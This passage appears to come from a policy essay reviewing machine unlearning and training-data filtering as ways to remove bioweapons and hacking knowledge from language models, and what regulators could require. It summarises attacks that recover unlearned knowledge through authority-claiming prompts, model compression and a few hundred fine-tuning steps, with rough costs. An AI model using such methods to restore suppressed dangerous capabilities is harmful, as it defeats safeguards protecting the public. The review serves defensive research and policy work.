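| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

All four methods did well on the similarity scores, which come from ordinary questions and run from 0 to 1, yet the attacks succeeded nearly as often as they did against the model that had unlearned nothing. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded in 45 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the method, compared with 82.5 to 90 percent for the two prompt styles that claimed authority. Testing only with multiple choice would therefore have made unlearning look most effective.

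These figures are alarming, but the study doesn't establish that the models had kept the facts, because it gives no attack results for a model that never learned about the two authors. One fact it counts as successfully recovered is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. If the unlearned models behave like a model that never saw the authors, as the similarity scores suggest, the same attacks might have "recovered" a good deal from that model too. However, 40 questions may be too few for the similarity scores to reveal a real difference.

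The judge is another weak point. A human checked ten of its decisions and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real one. Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and the number of words a response shares with the reference answer. That doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a wrong answer can also share many words with the reference. For example, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Cairo, Egypt" has six of the nine words in the correct answer.

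However, guessing is unlikely to explain everything. An easily guessed answer should leak from every model, but answers that leaked strongly from one unlearned model often did not leak strongly from another. The correlation between two methods' leakage scores ranged from about −0.02 to 0.29. Part of the 72.8 to 84.3 percent is probably real recovery, but the amount is unknown without the control.

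Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them without any tricks, and only 2.95 percent of the answers counted as leaks. This doesn't contradict the finding that forgetting carries over poorly between languages, because the model had learned about the authors in English and may never have been able to discuss them in Arabic or Japanese. Without figures for the original model in each language, we can't attribute the low leak rate to unlearning.

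### Compression

Hidden knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers usually compress a language model before people use it, by rounding its weights to save memory. With 4-bit compression, each weight takes one of 16 values. Unlearning often changes weights by much less than the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding can cancel the change.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calculates how large this mismatch is. In the relevant parts of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084. If gradient ascent spreads its changes over all eight billion weights and must do little damage to retained knowledge, each weight can change by only about 0.0000022. That is roughly 1/380 of the gap, so if the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, only about one weight in 380 has a different value after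 compression. In the paper's experiments, the changes were between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap.

Researchers measured how compression affects unlearning in May 2026, using WMDP's biology questions. For methods based on gradient ascent, accuracy rose again after compression, by up to 5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by 6 to 7 according to its introduction. Unlearning with other methods, such as NPO, seemed to survive compression, but at their standard settings these methods had lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 points. More aggressive settings lowered it further but also ruined the model's general knowledge.

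A rise of 5 to 7 points on a four-option test is modest. Sadhu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which compression restored up to 83 percent of the forgotten knowledge, so the effect depends on the model, the method and the measure. Even a small rise is a problem for a regulator because the developer may have measured the model before compressing it. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* points out that such a developer could release a model that has recovered knowledge without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the developer needs to test every compressed version it intends to release and, for an open-weight model, the forms of compression that other people are likely to use.

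Sadhu and colleagues propose MANSU, a method that prevents the rounding from cancelling the change. It finds the components that contribute most to the unwanted answers, then trains only those components, leaving alone the weights that matter most for retained knowledge. Finally, it enlarges any change that is too small until the rounded weight differs from the original. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the biology questions fell by another 4 points after compression instead of rising. The MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original, although their own criterion for preserving a model's abilities was 2 points.

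They also propose a measure of whether the original components still work as before, where 0 means nothing has changed and about 1 means the old mechanism has gone. MANSU scored 1.14. But when they edited a random set of the same number of components and got the same amount of forgetting, the score was still 0.74. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the right mechanism has gone. Surviving compression also doesn't show that the forgetting would survive retraining, because an attacker who retrains a model is trying to undo the change, while rounding would only undo it by accident.

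### Resistance to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning attacks are harder to withstand than compression. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies to support its claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. A step is one correction to the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. Methods designed to resist tampering do only slightly better. The best withstand at most several hundred steps, according to a 2026 consensus statement on AI safety research priorities, which Singapore organised with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

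With 16 examples per batch, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, counting repeats. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a language model from scratch, and is well within the means of a small group. Models whose developers kept the dangerous material out of the training data withstand more of this training.

Step counts are only a rough guide, because one attacker may use larger batches or bigger corrections than another. A method may also withstand several hundred steps of one attack but fail quickly against another. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model protected by RepNoise, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. They searched a wider range of training settings than they had for other methods, and reached an accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A developer who reports how many steps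 a model withstood should therefore also report how many kinds of attack the testers tried and how thoroughly they searched the training settings.

Results are better for single facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a method that identifies the internal patterns many pieces of knowledge share and leaves them out of the unlearning step, so the changes mainly affect what is specific to the target. On individual WMDP facts, this made unlearning much more durable than earlier methods did, with little loss of general performance. This fits the idea that facts are easier to remove than concepts, because a fact still has something specific to remove after the shared patterns are set aside. It is less clear what would be left of a broad concept.

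### Testing concepts and skills

All these experiments tested facts, or at most collections of facts about a subject. The Microsoft and Massachusetts study covered two fictitious people. WMDP comes closer to testing a concept, since its questions sample a whole field. If the sampled facts come back after retraining, the rest of the field is probably still in the weights. But if they don't come back, a developer can't conclude that the rest is gone, because the model may have lost the sampled facts and kept the understanding that connects them.

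Deeb and Roger's test is also hard to apply to a concept, because it needs independent facts and the parts of a concept support each other. If testers retrain a model on half of virology and it can then answer questions about the other half, the second half may have been hidden in the weights, or the model may have worked it out from the first. Testers need to know which happened to judge whether unlearning removed anything, but the difference matters less for weapons risk, because the model is equally useful to an attacker in both cases.

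The test does not work for skills, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because practice on one exercise helps with the next. The best substitute is probably to measure how much training the model needs to regain the skill. Deeb and Roger criticise this kind of measurement for lacking a reliable baseline. If a model relearns a skill in 200 steps, the skill may have been hidden, or it may be easy to learn. A control model that never learned the skill would provide the baseline. Suppose that a model with no experience of Perl needs 10,000 steps to reach a certain success rate. An unlearned model that reaches that rate in 200 steps must have kept most of the skill, while one that needs 9,000 has lost nearly all of it.

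The control has to match the unlearned model in everything except the skill. For Perl, it would need to know Python and other languages as well as the unlearned model does, because knowing them makes Perl easier to learn. The only sure way to get such a model is to train one from scratch on data that contains no Perl. That is affordable for small research models, but for a leading model it would cost about as much as training the original. The developer could then use the control, which never learned the skill, instead of the unlearned model.

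## Keeping dangerous material out of training

A developer can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, which is called data filtering. In the retraining formula, the developer chooses F in advance and runs Train(D ∖ F). Filtering directly produces the model that unlearning tries to imitate. An unlearned model often still has the knowledge in its weights, so an attacker only has to recover it. An attacker would have to teach a filtered model the subject, which should take more text and training.

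Filtering has to come before training, so it can't help with models that already exist. Mistakes are also expensive. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer may discover that a filter didn't work only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter for dangerous biology in unusual detail. They defined the topic using 24,453 example documents collected for the biology part of WMDP. They used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from these documents. A simple program then searched the training data for the terms and approved every document that contained fewer than two of them. This step took little computation and approved about 92 percent of the documents.

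The remaining documents needed closer reading, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. They removed those that scored above a threshold, trained new models from scratch on what was left, and tested the models' dangerous and ordinary knowledge. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the models.

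A classifier's accuracy on labelled examples is a poor guide to what a model will learn from the data it filters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared six ways for Anthropic to recognise text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was to describe the forbidden content to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ask it to judge each document. This was too expensive for the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the Claude-written documents they had used to compare the classifiers were too unlike real ones.

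### What slips through

A made-up example shows how the errors add up. Suppose a dataset has ten million documents, of which 100,000 are harmful. The keyword search flags 98 percent of the harmful documents and 8 percent of the harmless ones. The classifier then removes 95 percent of the harmful documents it sees and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
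| In the dataset | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Flagged by the keyword search | 98,000 | 792,000 |
| Removed by the classifier | 93,100 | 79,200 |
| Left in the training data | 6,900 | 9,820,800 |

The filter misses 6,900 harmful documents and discards only 0.8 percent of the harmless ones. But the losses would be concentrated in texts about disease, because those are what the keywords pick out. If the dataset has 300,000 harmless documents on infectious disease, and three quarters of the wrongly removed documents come from that group, the model loses a fifth of its training documents on the subject. Without the classifier, the filter would let through only 2,000 harmful documents but discard 792,000 harmless ones.

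These invented rates are fairly close to real ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier could find 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In the example, the second figure is 54 percent.

It is uncertain how much a model could learn from 6,900 documents, but it may not need many. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford note that the language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. That research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same is true of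 dangerous knowledge, larger datasets will need more accurate filters, because a filter that misses a fixed share of harmful documents will let more of them through.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they used the keyword search alone and removed every document it flagged, about 8 percent of the total. For a third, they also used the classifier, but only on the last 50 billion tokens.

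The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent, so the standard test would have been a poor measure of what filtering had removed. They therefore made two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model on the first version, and no better than chance on the second. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

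The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack through 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models dangerous knowledge.

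The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand more. They think finding good training text would be harder, and point to the high cost of making WMDP. But that cost also covered the test's questions, and the attack used only the documents. Collecting similar documents might cost much less, although detailed instructions for a real weapon would presumably be harder to find than the research papers in this test.

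Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert who had read the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

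### Other tests of filtering

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. With their best filter, Chen and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25. They describe this as a reduction of a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly after filtering. The unfiltered model knew little about the dangerous subject, so there was not much to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost third.

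In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported that filtering individual words worked better than filtering whole documents. A news story about a farm may contain one sentence on a disease, and their method removes that sentence's medical content while keeping the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

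The largest model trained with word filtering predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Word filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

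Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of the unfiltered one. For the largest models, word filtering required 13 times as much text as RMU when the researchers replaced medical words with a blank, and three times as much when the model could read the words but did not learn to predict them. Document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, required only 1.5 times as much as RMU. The two studies differ in subjects, models and measures, but a developer should not assume that filtering documents always makes a model ten times harder to attack.

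Filtering can also affect how well a model learns which questions to refuse. After document filtering, Rathi and Radford's model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Models trained on word-filtered data didn't have this problem. One of them refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones.

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the tests to models with five billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They kept virology in the training data, left out three other specialist subjects, and measured how well each model predicted text on those three. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with size. Both 2026 studies therefore support the idea that filtering works better in larger models, at least up to five billion weights.

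Evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suggest that the filter's details matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough of them for outsiders to work out what went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their training data without saying precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

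### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A company that wants to offer virology capabilities to a vetted laboratory, but not to the public, would have to train two models. Alternatively, it could train one model and confine its virology knowledge to a part of the network that the company can later switch off.

This idea comes from *Gradient Routing*, a 2024 proposal for controlling which weights learn from which examples. Shilov and colleagues developed it into selective gradient masking, the technique behind the six models that Wybitul and colleagues used to study entanglement. Before training, the developer reserves a small group of weights for the unwanted subject and sorts the data into three groups:

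| Text | Weights the model uses to make predictions | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the model was trained to work without them, so it should lose little else.

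The method's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. That is less than 1 percent of the 144 million tokens that a filter with the same labels would have let through. The leakage also fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

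They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and used the technique to remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. It took 325 steps when a filter had removed only biology articles from the training data, and 350 when the filter had also removed articles on neighbouring subjects. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training data, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original learning. The technique made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

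Roland and colleagues' method, called GRAM, gives each subject its own small module. In each layer that they modify, the output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the main module and the other Es are the specialist ones. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Updating the shared weights more often makes the model better at virology but makes the knowledge harder to remove. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 combinations of abilities. Before releasing the model's weights openly, the developer could delete the dangerous modules.

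In a test on a model with 800 million weights, the modules covered virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off worked about as well as filtering the training data. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions in the test, while GRAM needed one run and increased the number of active weights in the layers it modified by at most 10 percent.

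Roland and colleagues found that GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model predicted text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model. A lower figure means more thorough removal. Some of the remaining performance may come from general knowledge of English and science, which lets a model predict many of the words in a virology paper.

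The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They also trained only one model of each kind at two and five billion weights, and at five billion, GRAM's score on the virology knowledge it was supposed to keep did not fit the trend. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

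### Training a new model on an unlearned one

A developer with a finished model can try distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The developer first makes the teacher unlearn the unwanted subject. The teacher may still have the knowledge hidden in its weights, but the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs and has nothing to learn the subject from if those outputs reveal nothing about it.

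*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a version called UNDO that needs less compute. It adds noise to the unlearned model's weights, rather than starting with random ones, and then trains the model to match its earlier outputs. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities. In the experiments, UNDO made the removed capabilities harder to restore at every strength of attack. It also lowered the MMLU score of Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion weights, by an average of 4.88 percent.

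Distillation costs much more than ordinary unlearning. But companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway because smaller models are cheaper to run, and unlearning the subject first would add little to that cost. The student can only be as good as its teacher, however. If unlearning virology damaged the teacher's knowledge of immunology, the student will learn the damaged version. If the teacher's answers still reveal something about virology, the student may learn that too.

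### Drawing the boundary before training

All of these methods still require someone to define what counts as dangerous. Filters and gradient routing need labelled text, and distillation needs a teacher that has already unlearned the right things. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tackle this problem and instead adopted WMDP's definition of the target. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would detect text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of the most useful text may hardly mention medicine.

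Still, a badly drawn boundary does less harm in filtering than in unlearning. If a developer leaves out a virology paper, the model misses any immunology in it but keeps what it learns about immunology from other papers. This is probably why Rathi and Radford could remove so much medical knowledge with so little loss in biology. A developer can also replace the discarded documents with harmless ones on related subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did in part of their experiment.

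Broad filters may reduce a model's performance more as developers run short of new text, though. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines filters that remove low-quality text and finds that, with enough computing power and a limited supply of data, models do best without filtering. Developers filter for safety for a different reason, so the finding doesn't mean that they should stop.

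A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford's results are mildly reassuring, because their models were trained on plenty of biology and still could not infer enough medicine to pass an exam. But models of that size reason poorly. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses or from documents they find with a search tool.

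One commenter on Roland and colleagues' online post about GRAM argues that filtering would still be useful in that case. If a model has to read a large amount of virology before it can help with a weapon, the company running it has a chance to notice. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about models that have to reason at length to reach an answer. This is a good argument for filtering closed models, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer.

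### Specialist knowledge and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. Casper and colleagues broadly agree in their survey of the evidence, but they find that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it covers a niche topic. One possible reason is that a model trained on the rest of the field can quickly relearn or work out what a narrow filter removed. If so, developers have to choose between a narrow filter that achieves little and a broad one that removes a lot of useful science.

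GRAM's Lisp module is the closest thing to a test of a skill. Without it, the model predicted Lisp code less well, although it had learned to program in other languages. But Lisp is easy to label because it looks quite unlike most programming languages. Hacking is harder to label because much of it consists of understanding ordinary software well enough to see how it could fail, which a model learns from ordinary code.

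Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's computer security module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could hack into systems. Their results therefore leave open whether a model without the module could still hack. It might know less about published attacks but still be able to find a flaw in a program by reading it. It could also practise on test systems, because a computer can check whether an attack works. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. Filtering therefore looks more promising for specialist biology, which is harder to work out by reasoning alone, than for hacking.

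## What a rule could reasonably require

Neither filtering nor unlearning can yet produce a model that does everything except one dangerous thing. But a regulator can require a developer to state what its safeguards have achieved, in terms others can check. The developer would have to specify what content its claim covers, which tests it ran, how much retraining the result withstood, and which other capabilities the model lost.

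### Two statements by an imaginary developer

Suppose that a company called Norwell wants to publish the weights of a large language model. It has used unlearning to reduce what the model knows about biological weapons, and it tells the regulator:

> We have removed bioweapons knowledge from our model using state-of-the-art machine unlearning. Its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 76 to 27 percent, close to chance, and its general knowledge is intact.

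Even if all of this is true in some sense, the regulator learns very little from it. A model that scores near chance may still have the knowledge hidden in its weights, so the score doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. WMDP is public, so Norwell could have adjusted its method until this score fell. The "general knowledge" score is an average, which can hide a collapse in virology. Norwell also says nothing about fine-tuning, which is probably the first thing an attacker would try.

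A stronger statement, again with invented figures, might read:

> We tried to stop the model from helping people without laboratory training to obtain, grow or modify the 40 pathogens in Annex A. We did not try to reduce its knowledge of chemistry or computer security. An outside laboratory tested the files we intend to release, and compressed versions of them, on 600 open questions that we had not seen. The model answered 9 percent correctly, compared with 71 percent before unlearning. The laboratory then had six weeks and $50,000 to restore the knowledge. The best of its 120 fine-tuning runs raised the score to 24 percent. After the same training, a 2024 open-weight model scored 22 percent. When testers pasted relevant research papers into the prompt, our model answered 58 percent correctly, and we make no claim about users who already have such papers. The model's score fell from 78 to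 61 percent on university virology and from 80 to 75 percent on immunology. On 30 other subjects, no score fell by more than two points.

This version is less flattering to Norwell but much more useful. In it, Norwell doesn't claim that the knowledge has left the weights. The regulator can hire another laboratory to repeat the attack, or decide that $50,000 is too small a budget. Vaccine researchers can see what they would lose. Norwell would have to give the regulator the annex and the questions in confidence, since a detailed list of the knowledge the model mustn't contain could help an attacker.

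The comparison with the 2024 model is a compromise. A matching model that had never learned the subject would be a better control, but it would be very expensive. The older model shows roughly what an attacker could already achieve without Norwell's release, but if it is itself dangerous, matching it doesn't mean the new model is safe. With 600 questions, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

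Even the stronger statement can't promise that the model will never give a dangerous answer. One expert made this point to data-protection regulators in July 2025, at a roundtable organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. According to the summary in *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), tests can only show how likely a system is to behave as intended, although people tend to treat removal and suppression as yes-or-no matters.

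If testers try one kind of attack 300 times and it always fails, they can be fairly confident only that its success rate is below 1 percent. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At that success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A rule should therefore specify an acceptable success rate and a number of attempts, since no amount of testing can demonstrate a rate of zero.

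### Matching the test to the law

The experts at the roundtable also stressed that the right test depends on the purpose of the law. If a company uses unlearning to stop a model from copying books word for word, testers should look for exact copying, and a plot summary wouldn't count as a failure. If the purpose is to protect someone's privacy, testers should look for the private facts in any wording.

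Bogen and colleagues likewise recommend judging each method against a specific law. Suppressing a model's outputs may be enough for a law about what users see, but it probably won't satisfy one that requires a company to remove certain training data. For weapons, the most relevant measure is how much the model would help a particular kind of person cause harm. Norwell's 600 questions come closer to measuring this than WMDP does, but answering questions about pathogens still isn't the same as helping someone in a laboratory.

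The experts told the regulators that developers were not routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning to delete information, and that most were using filters instead. One difficulty was that unlearning information about bioweapons might make a model worse at science, or even at writing essays. Developers might also be reluctant to save up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, because leaving out a lot of data could make the new model less useful. Training from scratch may also become rare as a family of models matures, because its developer may update an existing model instead.

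Experts disagreed somewhat about what regulators should care about. At least one argued that they should consider what a model stores as well as what it normally outputs, because users can get around filters. Another suggested measures other than unlearning, such as paying or crediting people for their data. That might settle some complaints about copyright and privacy, but it wouldn't address the risk from weapons.

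Two of the researchers at the roundtable, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, had also worked on Bogen and colleagues' paper, so the agreement between the roundtable and the paper is not independent confirmation. But the Frontier Model Forum gives a similar account of what developers rely on.

### Reasonable efforts and acceptable results

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will improve significantly soon. They advise judges and policymakers to decide what "reasonable best efforts" would mean for each goal. A regulator might expect a company to remove certain training data and suppress related outputs. If the model still produced something similar afterwards, the regulator would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem, rather than seek a massive fine for that alone. Bogen and colleagues also want policymakers to treat unlearning as one tool among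 several, alongside others such as acceptable use policies and licences that forbid harmful uses.

This standard works well for Susan's phone number. If a chatbot reveals the number despite the company's efforts, the company can add a filter and search its training data again. Requiring perfection might prevent anyone from offering a chatbot.

The standard works less well for weapons, because a developer can make every reasonable effort with a method that doesn't work. According to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU code for general-purpose AI, appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art". Even state-of-the-art unlearning may leave an open-weight model whose dangerous capabilities a small group can restore, so the Code's separate requirement that risk be acceptable matters. A developer's efforts are relevant to how severely a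 court should punish it after an accident, but they are a poor reason to allow a dangerous release.

### Where unlearning could help with the AI Act

Marino and colleagues are more hopeful about unlearning, partly because many of the duties they examine have nothing to do with weapons.

Improving accuracy is among the most promising uses of unlearning. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system learned from some mislabelled scans. The provider can make the system unlearn those scans and measure whether it then makes fewer mistakes. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so the provider doesn't need a mathematical guarantee that the scans' influence is gone. Finding only some of the bad scans may be enough, although Marino and colleagues cite research suggesting that incomplete removal can backfire.

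The other uses are harder. Unlearning some confidential records can make it easier for an attacker to extract similar records that remain. Unlearning a record too thoroughly can also reveal that it was in the training data. A provider that hasn't yet trained its model would often do better to use differential privacy from the start. Marino and colleagues find that current unlearning methods mostly fail against data poisoning. They accept most of Bogen and colleagues' objections to relying on unlearning to prevent dangerous outputs, and consider formal guarantees for that use difficult or impossible to specify.

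They want researchers to find better ways to identify the data to unlearn and to control what else a model loses. They also want lawmakers to settle some legal questions. For example, if a provider corrects a training dataset that broke the Act's data quality rules, must it also remove the bad data's effect from models it has already trained? If so, unlearning might be a cheaper remedy than retraining.

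Their request that lawmakers explicitly endorse unlearning is riskier. Guidance that accepted unlearning without conditions might let Norwell comply with its first statement. Guidance would be safer if it accepted unlearning only for a named duty and required a suitable test. A diagnostic system would be tested for accuracy on new scans, and an open-weight model with dangerous knowledge for resistance to fine-tuning.

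### The almost-general-purpose computer

Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", and compare this hope with Felten's fallacy. Felten makes a stronger claim than theirs in his original post, Princeton CITP's *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*. He says a designer can build either a computer that can do everything any other computer can do, or a device that can do only a tiny fraction of it, with "no in-between". In a talk quoted in Slashdot's *Doctorow on the War on General Purpose Computing*, the writer Cory Doctorow described the lawmakers' demand as a computer that "runs all programs except for one program that freaks me out".

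Felten makes this claim because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. If a manufacturer removes one function, a user can write a program that reproduces it from the remaining functions, though the program may run more slowly.

A user can also supply deleted knowledge in a language model's prompt, but has to find it first. The deletion hardly matters to Felten's argument, which is about what is possible, but security depends heavily on whether an attack takes an afternoon or a year. Bogen and colleagues don't adopt the "no in-between" claim themselves. They accept that developers can constrain general-purpose technology in various ways, and deny only that any one method can block every harmful use.

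Partial restriction therefore has some value, but how much depends on whether one attacker's success helps the others. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and unlearning makes this too difficult for 95 of them. If the model runs on a company's servers, the other five could still misuse it. If its weights are public, one of those five could restore the knowledge and publish the result, and the 95 would only have to download it. Websites that distribute models could delete such copies, but people could still share them privately. So for an open-weight model, the attack budget in the regulator's test should be set for the most capable person who might share a restored copy, rather than for a typical attacker.

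### Hosted models and open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine unlearning with filters, monitoring and checks on who its users are. Suppose that unlearning, an output filter and a monitoring team each fail to stop one dangerous request in ten. If these failures were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. They aren't fully independent, because a disguised request may get past more than one safeguard for the same reason. Still, even mediocre unlearning can be worth having as one of several safeguards.

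Once a model is downloaded, unlearning is the only safeguard left, and fine-tuning may undo it. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers who build services on open-weight models have to add their own filters. A law could require businesses to do this, which would protect their customers from accidents but do little against someone planning an attack. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei similarly objects to banning American companies from using them, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

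A hosted model can also be withdrawn. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The episode shows that a company can quickly cut off access to a hosted model, but also that checks on users can be crude.

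This affects how often a regulator needs new evidence. Companies that sign the EU's Code must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP. A company that hosts its model can act on what it finds, but if a later test shows that unlearning has failed in an open-weight model, it is too late to do anything about the copies people have downloaded. If the cost of restoring the knowledge halves every year, an attack that costs $80,000 at release will cost $10,000 three years later. An open-weight developer therefore needs a much larger safety margin at release.

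### Funding better methods or restricting release

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that instead of banning open-weight models, the United States should fund safer ones. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave them in circulation. They are also close behind the best closed models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

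Hedlin wants American researchers to develop better ways of removing dangerous capabilities, along with safeguards that users can't easily strip out. The government would set criteria for performance and safety, and promise to pay developers only once their models met them, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. For unlearning, the criteria could resemble Norwell's second statement, so that the government paid for results that outside testers had confirmed.

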